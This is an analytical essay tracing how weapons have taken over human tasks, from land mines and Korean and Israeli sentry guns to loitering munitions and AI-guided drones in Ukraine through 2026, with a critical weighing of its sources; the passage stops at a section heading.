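An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or comes too close. It has no hands or sight, and it doesn't have to reach its target, because the victim comes to it. The ICRC counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. They are fully autonomous, since the person who lays a mine doesn't know who will set it off.

Histories of automated weapons can overlook mines, which long ago removed the human choice of individual victims without automating it. *Comment on Scharre*, for example, traces military autonomy through automatic machine guns, radar that aims guns and heat-seeking missiles. Gross writes that a person still identified the targets and chose to attack them in all these cases, and that AI could now automate that choice as well.

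Mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about 84% of them civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The count covers shells and bombs that failed to go off as well as mines. It also includes people hurt long after the fighting. Casualties in Syria rose by more than half as civilians returned home after the fall of the Assad government. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), from an international campaign against mines and cluster munitions, calls mines inherently indiscriminate because nobody can direct one at a particular person.

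Automated killing is therefore old. Selecting targets is harder and newer, though not entirely new. A heat-seeking missile selects by heat, and the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles, which the ICRC also classes as autonomous weapons, respond to objects that match a set profile. Almost all such systems have a human supervisor who can step in, and many are fixed in place. A weapon that moved among people without supervision and reliably distinguished fighters from everyone else would be new.

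Mines have killed without a human decision for generations, so the claim that force could be automated first is of little interest unless it means more than that. Armies that lay mines still post sentries, because a sentry can let a farmer through, shout a warning or take a prisoner. To replace the sentry, a machine would have to do at least some of these things.

How selective a weapon has to be also depends on what its user will accept. States first restricted mines and then banned anti-personnel ones because of their indiscriminate effects (ICRC 2026). Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have now left the treaty, citing regional security, while 162 countries remain bound by it. All five border Russia or are close to it. They already knew what mines do to civilians, so their withdrawal suggests that a state under threat may accept a weapon that selects its targets very poorly.

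### Cruise missiles, bomb disposal, demolition and arrest

A cruise missile flies itself over long distances and needs no dexterity to strike. It also needs little judgement on board if planners have chosen the target before launch. This works well for a fixed target such as a bridge, though a column of refugees may have started to cross it by the time the missile arrives. Cruise missiles have made the final approach automatically for decades, with people choosing the targets beforehand.

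Demolition takes more skill when something nearby has to survive. A contractor can flatten an isolated shed with heavy machinery and little care. If the shed shares a wall with an occupied house, the crew may have to take it down piece by piece, perhaps by hand near the shared wall, because only a few of the ways it could come down are acceptable. A more accurate weapon can solve the equivalent military problem without manual work, but only if there is some distance between the target and whatever has to be spared. There is no such distance when a soldier has to pull an armed man away from a hostage.

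Destroying a bomb can take less skill of hand than dismantling it. If the team can clear the area and blow up the device where it lies, a remotely driven robot with a simple arm may be enough. If the device is beside something valuable, or investigators need it intact, somebody has to take apart an object in unknown condition. *The future of robotic disassembly* (Ameur, Tabaa and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on discarded electronics and finds that disassembly can be harder to automate than assembly. The objects arrive worn, altered or damaged, one object may need several tools, and disassembly instructions are rare. Robots have nevertheless dismantled M55 rockets filled with nerve agent, but they did so in a specialised plant and the rockets were all of one known type, which made the work more like ordinary production.

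Mine clearance also involves a long search, whereas a mine needs no perception to kill. At least 65 countries and other areas probably contain anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), and clearance teams made less land safe in 2025 than the year before. In Cambodia, heavy machinery prepares the ground for teams that use rats to detect mines by smell.

An arrest has none of the features that make a strike easy. The officer has to take hold of somebody who may fight back, supply the force and judge how much is enough, and bring the person in alive and preferably unhurt. There are many more ways to injure a suspect than to handcuff one properly. Apples don't resist, yet the apple-picking robot still bruised more of them than people did.

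An arrest also needs perception and judgement. The ICRC points out that no single gesture counts everywhere as surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. A machine could avoid some of the handling by ordering the person to walk into a cell and locking the door, but somebody would still have to lift a person who was wounded or refused to move.

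## Sentry guns and remote weapon stations on borders

A gun bolted to a border post is the easiest kind of guard to automate because it doesn't have to move or take hold of anybody. The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* pointed out that designers of a stationary gun can ignore the problems mobile machines have with power, communications and traction. The gun can run on mains electricity and send its pictures through a cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. Its cameras look at the same strip of ground all year. If nobody is supposed to be there, the software only has to tell people from deer and bushes, which is much easier than telling soldiers from civilians.

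A fixed gun also can't stray across a border. South Korea's army chief proposed using robots and drones for dangerous work in the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the buffer strip between the two Koreas, after a mine injured three South Korean soldiers there in September 2026. *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the authorities are still studying how to do this safely, because a machine could cross the border by accident.

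South Korea has been trying for two decades to automate part of the work of guarding the DMZ, which is about 250 km long and 4 km wide. If machines can replace guards anywhere, they should be able to do it there.

### South Korea's SGR-A1

The SGR-A1 is a sentry gun, a fixed gun that detects and tracks intruders by itself. Samsung Techwin, then the Samsung group's defence company, developed it with Korea University. At its unveiling in 2006, a South Korean deputy minister said it combined surveillance, tracking, firing and voice recognition in a single unit. The government expected to buy 1,000 at $200,000 each for the northern border, the coast and military airfields, according to Engadget's *South Korean "gun-toting sentries" to protect, serve* (2006).

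The sentry guns were meant to save labour, because South Korea guards its border with conscripts and planners already expected falling birth rates to make them scarce. Samsung Techwin also argued that machines would do the job better. Its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak, quoted by We Are The Mighty, said that soldiers easily fall asleep or lose concentration.

*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) lists the robot's equipment as three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, software that picks out targets, and a light machine gun. The robot can give a spoken warning and recognise some signs of surrender, such as raised hands. SlashGear's *Everything We Know About Samsung's Machine Gun Robots* describes an escalation from an alarm to rubber bullets to live fire. Published figures for the robot's night-vision range vary from 500 metres to about two kilometres, so they are a poor guide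 to its performance in fog or undergrowth.

In South Korea's first long test, a year of trials that ended in autumn 2007, the sensors could not reliably detect refugees or North Korean soldiers trying to cross. The country halted its plan to replace guards along parts of the border, according to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008). Motorized aiming was already routine by then, but it was still hard to detect a person on rough ground at night, and keeping watch takes up nearly all of a sentry's time.

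A second, small trial began in 2010 at a guard post in the central part of the DMZ. International Business Times reported that the installation combined two robots and cost 400 million won ($343,600), or roughly $172,000 per robot. The order for 1,000 does not seem to have followed. South Korea keeps the number of SGR-A1s secret, so outsiders don't know how many it installed or how many still work.

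### Can the guns fire by themselves?

Accounts conflict on whether the SGR-A1 can fire without a human decision. In 2007 Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, told an engineering magazine that a human, not the robot, should make the ultimate decision about shooting. Velez-Green infers from this that the robot could make the decision, since otherwise Yoo would not have needed to say that it shouldn't. He also cites a California Polytechnic State University report for the US Office of Naval Research that describes an autonomous mode. But Samsung told *Popular Science* in 2007 that a person had to turn a key before pressing the fire button, and Huh said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire".

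Descriptions of the 2010 trial match Huh's account of how the army used the gun. Army Technology, citing the South Korean news agency Yonhap, reported that the robot alerted a command centre, which could order it to open fire. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons and had no reason to understate the robot's autonomy, wrote that it fires if a human gives the command. The group called it a "precursor" to a fully autonomous weapon.

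Both sets of claims could be true. Once a machine can track a person and point a gun, letting it fire takes little more engineering, so Samsung may well have built an automatic mode that the army never switched on. The company's denials don't settle the matter because, as Velez-Green notes, neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an autonomous gun without a public outcry. The evidence suggests that automatic fire was feasible by 2007, but there is no good evidence that South Korea has used it.

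A second South Korean gun, DoDAAM's Super aEgis II, has a clearer history. The turret weighs about 200 kg and carries a heavy machine gun or a grenade launcher. StrategyPage (2011) reported that it could spot a person at 3,000 metres by day and 2,200 by night, and that South Korea was installing it along the DMZ, with human operators controlling whether it could fire. A DoDAAM engineer told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically, but that all the customers asked for safeguards because they worried the gun might make a mistake. The company then required an operator to enter a password before the gun could shoot.

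Buyers might want that because of false alarms. Suppose South Korea had bought its 1,000 guns and each mistook something for an intruder once a month. That would make 12,000 false alarms a year, or about 33 a day, on a border where real crossings are rare. A person could dismiss each one in a minute, but guns that fired automatically would shoot at 33 wrong targets a day. Most of these would be animals, but some might be South Korean soldiers.

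The DMZ isn't as empty as its designers assumed, either. Yoo said, "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy", and Velez-Green argues that the absence of civilians makes this a reasonable rule. But Daeseong-dong, a farming village, lies in the southern half of the zone. South Korean soldiers also work in the zone, including the three the mine injured in September, and North Korean defectors sometimes walk across it.

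### Who guards the Korean border in 2026

Soldiers do most of the guarding on South Korea's border with North Korea. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that about 22,000 troops staff the guard posts near the DMZ, and that the defence ministry plans to cut this to 6,000 by 2040 and replace many of them with AI surveillance. Averaged over the whole border, the number would fall from 88 soldiers per kilometre to 24. The ministry has little choice, because the armed forces shrank from about 560,000 people in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025. The defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, says that keeping long lines of troops along the fence is now "physically impossible".

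The army is also reorganising the people who will remain. Brigades now take turns guarding the main line of outposts. Hwang (2026), in *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI*, reports that the army will create the first two specialised guard units on 1 October 2027 and assess how they perform before forming larger ones. The combat units stationed behind the line will then be free to train.

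This plan mainly automates watching, which could greatly reduce the number of soldiers needed even without arming any machine. In a hypothetical example, ten posts with two sentries each, in three shifts a day, need 60 soldiers. If cameras covered all ten posts, each shift would need three people to watch the screens and a squad of eight to respond. That makes 33 soldiers, a saving of nearly half. The saving is limited by the response squad, which is still needed to go and meet whoever is at the fence.

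Even the surveillance is behind schedule. In April 2026 a South Korean general acknowledged that the army could not at first apply AI to the outposts' surveillance system, according to Asia Business Daily's *Army to Equip Soldiers with Drones Like Rifles*. The same newspaper's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them* reported that the defence ministry had about 1% of the specialised AI chips it needed and no data centre for more.

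The plans also include armed machines, but on a small scale. South Korea is rebuilding a guard post inside the DMZ that it demolished under a 2018 agreement with the North. Asia Business Daily's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs* describes a tower with radar, cameras, laser sensors, and remotely fired machine guns and grenade launchers. Soldiers will go there for operations but won't live there in peacetime. The post will cost 14.4 billion won and should be ready in 2029. It is a pilot project for one of South Korea's roughly 50 to 60 guard posts in the zone. Its remotely fired weapons belong to the first stage of the ministry's longer-term plan, *Defense Innovation 4.0*, in which combat systems progress from remote control to pilot automation and eventually full automation.

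In July 2026 the South Korean military found that soldiers of the 1st Corps, on the western front, had been standing guard with unloaded weapons. They had been told to leave the ammunition beside their heavy machine guns, according to Prokerala's *South Korea to inspect all Army corps*. By October, inspectors had found cases in every front-line corps, and Edaily's *전방 전 군단 ‘빈총 경계’…합참·지작사는 실태 몰랐다* (2026) reported that the top commands had not properly known about the practice. An army can evidently guard a border for some time without being ready to fire at once, which supports the view that a sentry's main work is watching. The practice also suggests that commanders who won't let trained soldiers keep their guns loaded may be slow to let a machine fire.

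### Israel's remotely fired guns

Israel has gone further than South Korea in using uncrewed armed posts. From 2007 it built a line of small fortified towers along the Gaza fence, a few hundred metres apart, each with a machine gun under a protective cover. Soldiers in a control room, many of them young women doing their military service, watched the camera feeds and fired with a joystick once a commander had approved. The system, whose Hebrew name means "sees-fires", was remote-controlled, although Israeli officers discussed more automatic versions when the project began.

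The army has used these guns to kill. After a visit to a control room in 2010, the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported that the operators had shot people whom the army described as militants. Outsiders can rarely check such descriptions. The army also enforced a no-go strip on the Gazan side of the fence, where Palestinian farmers had land, and human rights groups documented its soldiers shooting civilians there. Public accounts seldom include whether a shot came from a tower or from a soldier with a rifle, so outsiders cannot work out how often the remote guns hit the wrong person.

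In 2022 Israel mounted remotely operated turrets in populated areas of the West Bank, at a checkpoint in Hebron and above the al-Aroub refugee camp. The Associated Press reported that the turrets could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, and used AI to track targets. A soldier decides whom to aim at and when to fire. Witnesses in al-Aroub said the turret fired tear gas at young people throwing stones.

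These turrets disperse crowds, which is a different job from that of the guns at Gaza. Dispersing a crowd is coercion, so it is closer to police work than anything in the DMZ. The turrets can drive people off a street, but soldiers in the camp still have to search houses and arrest stone-throwers. The software also can't treat everyone in view as an enemy, because most of them live in the camp.

### The Gaza fence on 7 October 2023

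By 2021 Israel had added a barrier about 65 km long around Gaza, with cameras, radar and an underground wall. On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked this system before its fighters crossed. According to *The New York Times*, small drones struck surveillance towers, the relay stations that carried the army's mobile communications, and the remotely fired guns. The soldiers in the control rooms could no longer see parts of the fence or shoot along it. Thousands of attackers came through gaps they had blown or bulldozed. At the Nahal Oz base near the fence, they killed more than 50 soldiers, including unarmed conscripts whose job was to watch the screens.

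The guns failed together because they shared the same weaknesses, like drones that are all disabled by the same jamming. Human sentries in separate posts can also fail together if they are asleep or surprised, but a sentry who loses radio contact can still see and shoot.

Relying on the machines, the army had also thinned out its troops along the border and moved some to the West Bank. Israel Ziv, a retired general, told *The New York Times* that the reduction had seemed reasonable because the fence had come to look invincible. When the guns stopped working, too few soldiers were nearby to take over, and reinforcements took hours to reach many of the places under attack.

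The technology was only partly to blame. Human observers had noticed Hamas fighters rehearsing in the months before the attack, but senior officers discounted their reports. The attackers also overran bases full of soldiers, so a few more sentries in the towers might have been killed too. For 15 years the guns had coped with individuals and small groups, who accounted for most incidents at the fence, but they could not hold it against a large, planned assault. The Register had foreseen a similar limit for the SGR-A1, predicting that it would serve as a "sacrificial tripwire" in a full-scale war because an army's heavier weapons would easily destroy it.

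A thin guard force can therefore rely on sensors and remote guns for routine work if enough soldiers are close behind to take over when the equipment fails. South Korea's plan at least keeps combat units behind the line. But those units will come from the same shrinking army, and the government would repeat Israel's mistake if it later cut them because the border looked secure.

### Guns on vehicles

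Most remote weapon stations are on vehicles. Each is a gun on a motorised mount with a camera beside it, which a soldier inside the vehicle aims and fires using a screen. This keeps the gunner behind armour and out of an open hatch. South Korea is replacing the crewed turrets on its amphibious assault vehicles with remote weapon stations, according to Shephard Media's *First South Korean vehicles await RWS*. Janes reports that a 47.6 billion won project will add stations to some of the army's wheeled armoured vehicles by 2029.

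With a remote weapon station, the gunner sits in a different place but does the same job, and someone also has to load the gun. The amphibious vehicle's old turret holds 200 machine-gun rounds ready to fire, enough for less than half a minute of continuous shooting. On many stations a soldier has to open a hatch and reach outside to reload or clear a jam, although some designs allow reloading from inside. Clearing a jam involves grasping, pulling and fitting, much like the factory tasks that are hard for robots. Guns in fixed towers need the same care, but a technician can usually do it on a quiet day.

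The table shows who or what does each part of a guard's work with these systems. For firing, "machine" means only that motors and software point and fire the gun after a person has decided to fire.

| Function | SGR-A1 | Super aEgis II | Gaza fence guns | West Bank turrets | Vehicle stations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watch | Machine | Machine | Machine and person | Person, by camera | Person, by camera |
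| Detect | Machine | Machine | Machine and person | Mostly person | Mostly person |
| Identify | Machine picks out people; a person judges who they are | Machine picks out people; a person judges who they are | Person | Person | Person |
| Warn | Machine or person, by loudspeaker | Machine or person, by loudspeaker | Person | Person | Person |
| Decide | Person in reported use; accounts of an automatic mode conflict | Person; the original version could fire automatically | Person | Person | Person |
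| Fire | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Reload | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Detain | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |

People make the decision to fire mainly because governments and buyers want them to, so a change of policy could quickly give that decision to the machine. Policy alone could not automate reloading or detaining people, because both require hands, which none of these guns have.

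### Could a sentry gun prevent a war?

Velez-Green argues that sentry guns could deter attacks, and that they should be allowed to fire unless an operator stops them. He reasons that leaders start wars and raids when they expect to gain and think they will probably succeed, and that a stronger defence lowers their chances. Robots will raise the alarm sooner than human sentries, who get tired, frightened and bored. But if the guns need permission to fire, several groups crossing at different places could overwhelm the control room, because one operator can't manage many guns at once. Seoul is only about 35 miles from the DMZ, so the first minutes matter. On his argument, guns that fire without waiting for permission would make an attack more likely to fail and so less likely to happen.

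Velez-Green was answering campaigners such as the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wanted a complete ban, partly because states that risk no soldiers may go to war more readily. Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator, warned in 2013 that war might no longer be a last resort. Velez-Green accepts that this could be true of some robots. But a fixed gun can't be used to invade another country, and he proposes that states keep such guns fixed and short-ranged to make their defensive purpose plain. This is a good answer to the fear of invasions that risk no soldiers.

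It does less to show that the guns deter. A threat deters only if the other side knows about it, and Velez-Green says that South Korea could not admit to having a gun that fires by itself. North Korea may suspect it anyway, but it is odd to rely on a secret capability for deterrence. The guns are also weakest against an invasion, the attack that matters most. A light machine gun in a known place might stop a few infiltrators, but artillery could destroy it before the invasion began. The Gaza guns were publicly known, and Hamas planned its attack around them.

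An automatic gun could also start the fight it was meant to prevent. When North Korean soldiers cross the border line today, the South responds with broadcasts and warning shots, according to the newspaper's report on the rebuilt guard post. Some soldiers cross by accident and turn back. A gun that treats everyone in the zone as an enemy might kill them before they could. Velez-Green's safeguards would let an operator turn the gun off by remote signal or with a switch on the machine. He concedes that the operator would probably be too late to save the first victims. Killing even a few soldiers on the Korean border could bring return fire.

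His argument for speed is the hardest to dismiss, because on 7 October the attackers did overwhelm the people watching the screens. But automatic fire would not have saved the guns that drones had already destroyed.

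## Armed drones and loitering munitions

People flew the small drones that knocked out Israel's border guns in October 2023. Unlike those guns, a drone has to travel to its target. A strike involves finding possible targets, choosing one, steering the weapon to it, and committing to the strike. A machine can do any of these jobs and leave the others to people.

Armies have handed jobs over to machines unevenly over time. An Israeli weapon from the 1980s could already choose its own target, while many of the drones that hit soldiers in Ukraine in 2026 needed a pilot for the whole flight.

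### Large drones flown from far away

The United States began firing missiles from Predator drones in 2001. The Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, have no crew on board, but a crew in a ground station, sometimes on another continent, still does nearly all the work. One person flies the aircraft and another points the cameras. Analysts watch the video for people and vehicles, a commander approves the target, and the crew fires. The missile then steers itself to the spot the crew has marked, as it would if fired from a crewed aircraft.

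Flying the aircraft remotely kept the crew safe and let a fresh crew take over in mid-flight, so the aircraft could stay up for longer. But a large, slow drone is easy to shoot down. Bronk and Watling left the Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 out of their study of drones for land forces because both work best where nobody contests the airspace. They cite a 2023 article reporting that the TB2 had practically disappeared from the war in Ukraine a year after being hailed as the country's saviour. Armies that face real air defences have moved towards drones cheap enough to lose on every flight.

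### Harpy and Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. Its crew picks an area and launches it. The Harpy then circles for hours, searching for radar transmissions. It compares any signal it detects with a stored list of hostile radar types and dives on the radar if it matches. People set only the area and the list, and nobody confirms the target, so the Harpy is fully autonomous.

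The electronics of the time could do this because a working radar sends out a strong signal with a recognisable pattern, and few civilian objects transmit anything similar. The Harpy doesn't need an image of its target or an understanding of the scene, but it also can't detect whether the radar is next to a school. The defenders can save the radar by switching it off, though they then can't see approaching aircraft, which may be all the attacker wanted.

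The Harop, a later weapon from the same company, carries a camera and a radio link. An operator watches the video, chooses a target, which need not be transmitting, and can call off the attack. Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020. Armenian officials said that one hit a bus carrying volunteers to the front in 2016. A list of radar types would not have helped identify the bus as a target, because a bus emits no military signal and looks the same whether it carries fighters or civilians.

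With the newer weapon, a person thus took back a task that had been automated, although the weapon can still home in on radars by itself. Its users wanted to attack more kinds of target, and software could not yet recognise most of them. How much a weapon can do alone has depended at least as much on how easily software can recognise its targets as on how recently it was designed.

### Lancets, Shaheds and FPV drones

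The Lancet is a Russian loitering munition. Another drone usually finds the target, and the Lancet's operator then steers it by video. In 2023, Russia added software that can lock on to a target and follow it for the last stretch of the flight.

The Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia builds as the Geran, was at first closer to a slow, cheap cruise missile. Planners choose a fixed target and enter its location before launch. The drone then flies there by satellite navigation without anyone watching it arrive. Russia later fitted some with cameras and radio links so that an operator could steer them. When one of these loses its link, it normally searches for a target until its fuel runs out, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser quoted in NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026).

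FPV drones are small and cheap, and a pilot steers them all the way to the target through a live video feed. Most carry explosives on a one-way flight. Finding their targets is already partly automated. Ukraine's battlefield data system, Delta, has a video-analysis tool that uses AI to pick out possible targets and pass them to strike units. Some of the desk work behind a strike is even more automated. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that AI replaces 99% of human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text.

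| Weapon | Finds the target | Chooses it | Steers at the end | Commits to the strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaper | Crew and analysts | Person | Missile, to a spot the crew marks | Person |
| Harpy | Machine, in an area people set | Machine, from a list of radar types | Machine | Machine |
| Harop with its camera | Person | Person | Person or machine | Person |
| Lancet | Person, usually with a second drone | Person | Person, or software after lock-on | Person |
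| Original Shahed | Planners, before launch | Planners, before launch | Machine | Planners, by launching it |
| FPV drone | Person, often with software | Person | Person | Person |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Person, often with software | Person | Software | Person |

Machines have taken over steering more often than the other three jobs, and it is the only one that requires manual skill. People still choose the target in every row except the Harpy's.

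### Why jamming pushes designers towards autonomy

A drone pilot needs a two-way radio link to send commands and receive video. A jammer blocks the link with noise, and the pilot's screen goes blank. The link tends to be weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone is far from its pilot, close to the ground and near any jammers that protect the target. Satellite navigation signals are even fainter by the time they reach the ground.

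Designers can counter jamming by moving jobs that depend on a signal onto the drone itself, one at a time. Software that compares the ground below with stored images can replace satellite navigation. The Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, points out that American Tomahawk cruise missiles used this method in the 1980s. Terminal guidance can replace the radio link for the last stretch of the flight. If the drone also selects its own target, it doesn't have to send back any video. An army that takes these steps only to counter jamming can end up with a weapon that chooses whom to kill, even if it never wanted one.

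With terminal guidance, the operator flies the drone towards the target, finds it on the screen and marks it. The software stores what the marked object looks like and keeps the drone pointed at it, even if the object moves or the video drops out. The software doesn't look for targets, and it can't judge whether the operator marked the right one. If the link has gone, the operator can't call the drone back.

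The software can also lose its target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such software for almost two years called it "raw" in May 2025. He said it had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. At that range, the software would control a drone flying at 100 km/h for less than the last 18 seconds of its flight. CSIS gives longer ranges, about 1 km on average in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions. The two accounts may concern different drones and cameras, and CSIS relied partly on interviews with companies that sell the software.

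Those moments matter only if the pilot still has a video feed when the target comes into view, because someone must mark the target before terminal guidance can help. The head of another Ukrainian company said in 2024 that Russia had put its jammers along the front line rather than beside the targets, making it hard for drones to stay connected after launch.

Fibre-optic cable solves that problem without any autonomy. The drone unwinds a hair-thin cable as it flies, and commands and video travel through the cable, so jamming can't disrupt them. The pilot sees a clear picture until impact. Wire-guided missiles have worked on the same principle for decades. Russia began using fibre-optic drones widely in mid-2024, and the Institute for the Study of War reports that both sides turned to them while software for recognising targets was still disappointing.

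However, the cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits how far the drone can fly, which keeps the pilot near the front. Within the cable's range, an army that wants precision has little reason to let software choose the target. The pressure towards autonomy should be strongest on drones that fly farther, such as those aimed at Kyiv, which is well beyond the reach of any cable.

### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

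In March 2021 a panel of experts monitoring the United Nations arms embargo on Libya published a report that many newspapers took as the first account of a robot hunting people by itself. The panel described a 2020 offensive in which forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar with armed drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish loitering munition with rotors. The panel wrote that their operators had programmed these systems to attack without a data link, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

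The panel had good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, which was what mattered for the embargo, but much less evidence of how it was used. The report doesn't describe a specific attack in which a Kargu-2 selected its own target, or attribute any specific death to the weapon. Its sentence about programming could describe what the weapon did in Libya or only what the manufacturer had built it to do. The report also doesn't establish whether the software was searching for people, vehicles or something an operator had already marked.

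The head of STM, the Turkish company that makes the Kargu-2, later said that it can't attack unless an operator presses a button. He had an obvious reason to say so, though a company selling drones also has a reason to advertise their autonomy. As in the dispute over South Korea's sentry gun, the capability was plausible, but outsiders had no record of its use. They would have needed the weapon's software or data to settle the matter, because a strike chosen by software looks the same from the ground as one chosen by a pilot.

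### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

Investigators in Ukraine obtained such evidence in the summer of 2026. On 3 July, Beskrestnov said that Russia had begun mass use of an autonomous version of the Molniya, a winged attack drone, against the city of Zaporizhzhia (DSnews, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, 2026). Three days later, a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the city and killed three people.

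The *New York Times* investigated the strike, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian experts believe no person steered the drone. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also carried small commercial computers, and the one in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted. The experts found that it held terrain images for keeping to the route and code listing the kinds of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack.

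The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was flying the drone at the end. They don't by themselves prove that the drone selected a target, because a drone following stored images to a fixed point wouldn't need an antenna either. The main evidence for selection is the code, which Ukrainian experts read. The newspaper's reporters saw and photographed the computers in two similar wrecks, but the wreck of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article.

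If the experts are right, people still made part of the choice, although Meduza's headline calls the drone "fully autonomous". Operators sent it to a particular petrol station, where the software was to pick the final target, probably propane tanks. Similarly, with the Harpy, people set the area and the type of target and the machine does the rest. But the two recognise targets differently. A machine with a camera and some training images can in principle recognise anything with a distinctive shape, including things that civilians use every day.

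The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that a drone heading for tanks failed to get round a nearby building and blew up beside it, killing three civilians. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system. The software had not selected any of the three people, but they were standing near its target.

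Ukraine says Russia has tested autonomous drones at Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukrainian forces are testing AI that selects targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. By late August nobody had reported deaths from those tests.

### Kyiv, 2 December 2026

On 2 December Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs in daylight with 29 jet-powered drones, killing nine people, injuring 47 and damaging apartment buildings, the opera house and the German embassy. Beskrestnov attributed the scattered hits to the city's defences. One jamming system stops Shaheds from using satellite navigation, and another cuts the radio link to those an operator steers. He said the drones were therefore relying on their own guidance and hitting the city essentially "anywhere".

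This is weaker evidence than investigators had in Zaporizhzhia. Beskrestnov inferred the autonomy from the pattern of that day's strikes, but drones that had lost their way might have left a similar pattern. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that the drones used an autonomous guidance system and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but she doesn't say that the drones over Kyiv were of those designs. The Molfar study similarly treats automatic lock-on, and guidance that continues after the link is lost, as capabilities Russia already uses, but relies on reports from Ukrainian intelligence for drones and cruise missiles that choose their own targets.

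Kryzhanivska also reports that some analysts think Russia is flying its drones by day, when they are less effective, to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. That would fit a technology still in testing, and would mean Russia can tolerate poor results for now.

### Who hit the 302,000?

Ukraine's forces killed or wounded 302,000 Russian troops with drones between 1 January and 25 October 2026, about 1,000 a day, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026). Units upload video of every hit to Delta, and Brave1, a government body that supports defence technology, verifies the footage.

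Video makes the figure more credible than most wartime claims about enemy losses, but it leaves some doubts. The ministry doesn't separate the killed from the wounded, which is often impossible from drone video. A soldier hit by two drones might be counted twice. Units also earn points for verified hits and can exchange the points for drones and other equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many hits as they can. Even if the true number were a third lower, drones would be hitting well over 600 Russian soldiers a day.

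None of this measures automation. Artillery caused most of the casualties of the First World War, but people operated the guns. The ministry's figure doesn't distinguish drones that people flew all the way to the target from drones that used AI guidance, and neither Ukraine nor Russia seems to have published how many strikes in 2026 were of each kind.

The best available hit rates are also from 2025 or earlier. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, including the final approach, raised the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so units could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The improvement may be smaller than it looks. CSIS also says success became three to four times more likely, which fits only the low end of the improvement implied by its ranges. The figures come from a study based on interviews with officers and manufacturers, not a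 trial comparing similar crews attacking similar targets with and without the software. Ukrainian forces also expected strikes to land within a "reasonable radius", so some successes may not have been direct hits.

Suppose that AI-guided drones succeed 75% of the time and hand-flown ones 15%. If 10 of every 100 drones use AI guidance, those 10 score 7.5 hits and the other 90 score 13.5, so the AI-guided drones account for 36% of the hits. They would account for half if they made up a sixth of all launches. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds it built that year. On these assumptions, that share would have produced 2.5% of the hits. The share has surely grown since, but nobody outside the armed forces can say whether it has passed a sixth. Drones that people flew all the way may well have hit most of the 302,000, although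 the public figures aren't enough to confirm it.

The monthly casualty totals are weak evidence that AI guidance did not spread quickly through the drone force and multiply its hit rate. If it had, Russian casualties might have climbed steeply. They came to about 950 a day in January, 1,130 in April, 900 in June and 1,110 in October, although Ukraine's procurement agency contracted for four times as many drones that year as in 2025. Russian countermeasures may have cancelled out gains in accuracy, or Russian soldiers may have exposed themselves less. Some of the extra drones will also have been used against vehicles, or not yet have arrived.

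The evidence on who chose the targets is firmer. Meduza reported in August that both armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on after an operator had picked the target. Such strikes are still remote-controlled. A person probably chose the target in nearly all of the 302,000, whatever share involved AI.

Terminal guidance can still save labour. If a crew needs two drones to do what used to take eight, it can hit several times as many targets. CSIS also found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, which eases the shortage of skilled pilots that Noah Smith's essay named as a limit on drone forces. The software takes over a skill, but a soldier still operates the drone. Whether the army needs fewer soldiers depends on how it uses the time it saves. Ukraine is short of people and under attack, so it has good reason to use that time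 for more strikes.

### How the 2025 verdict has aged

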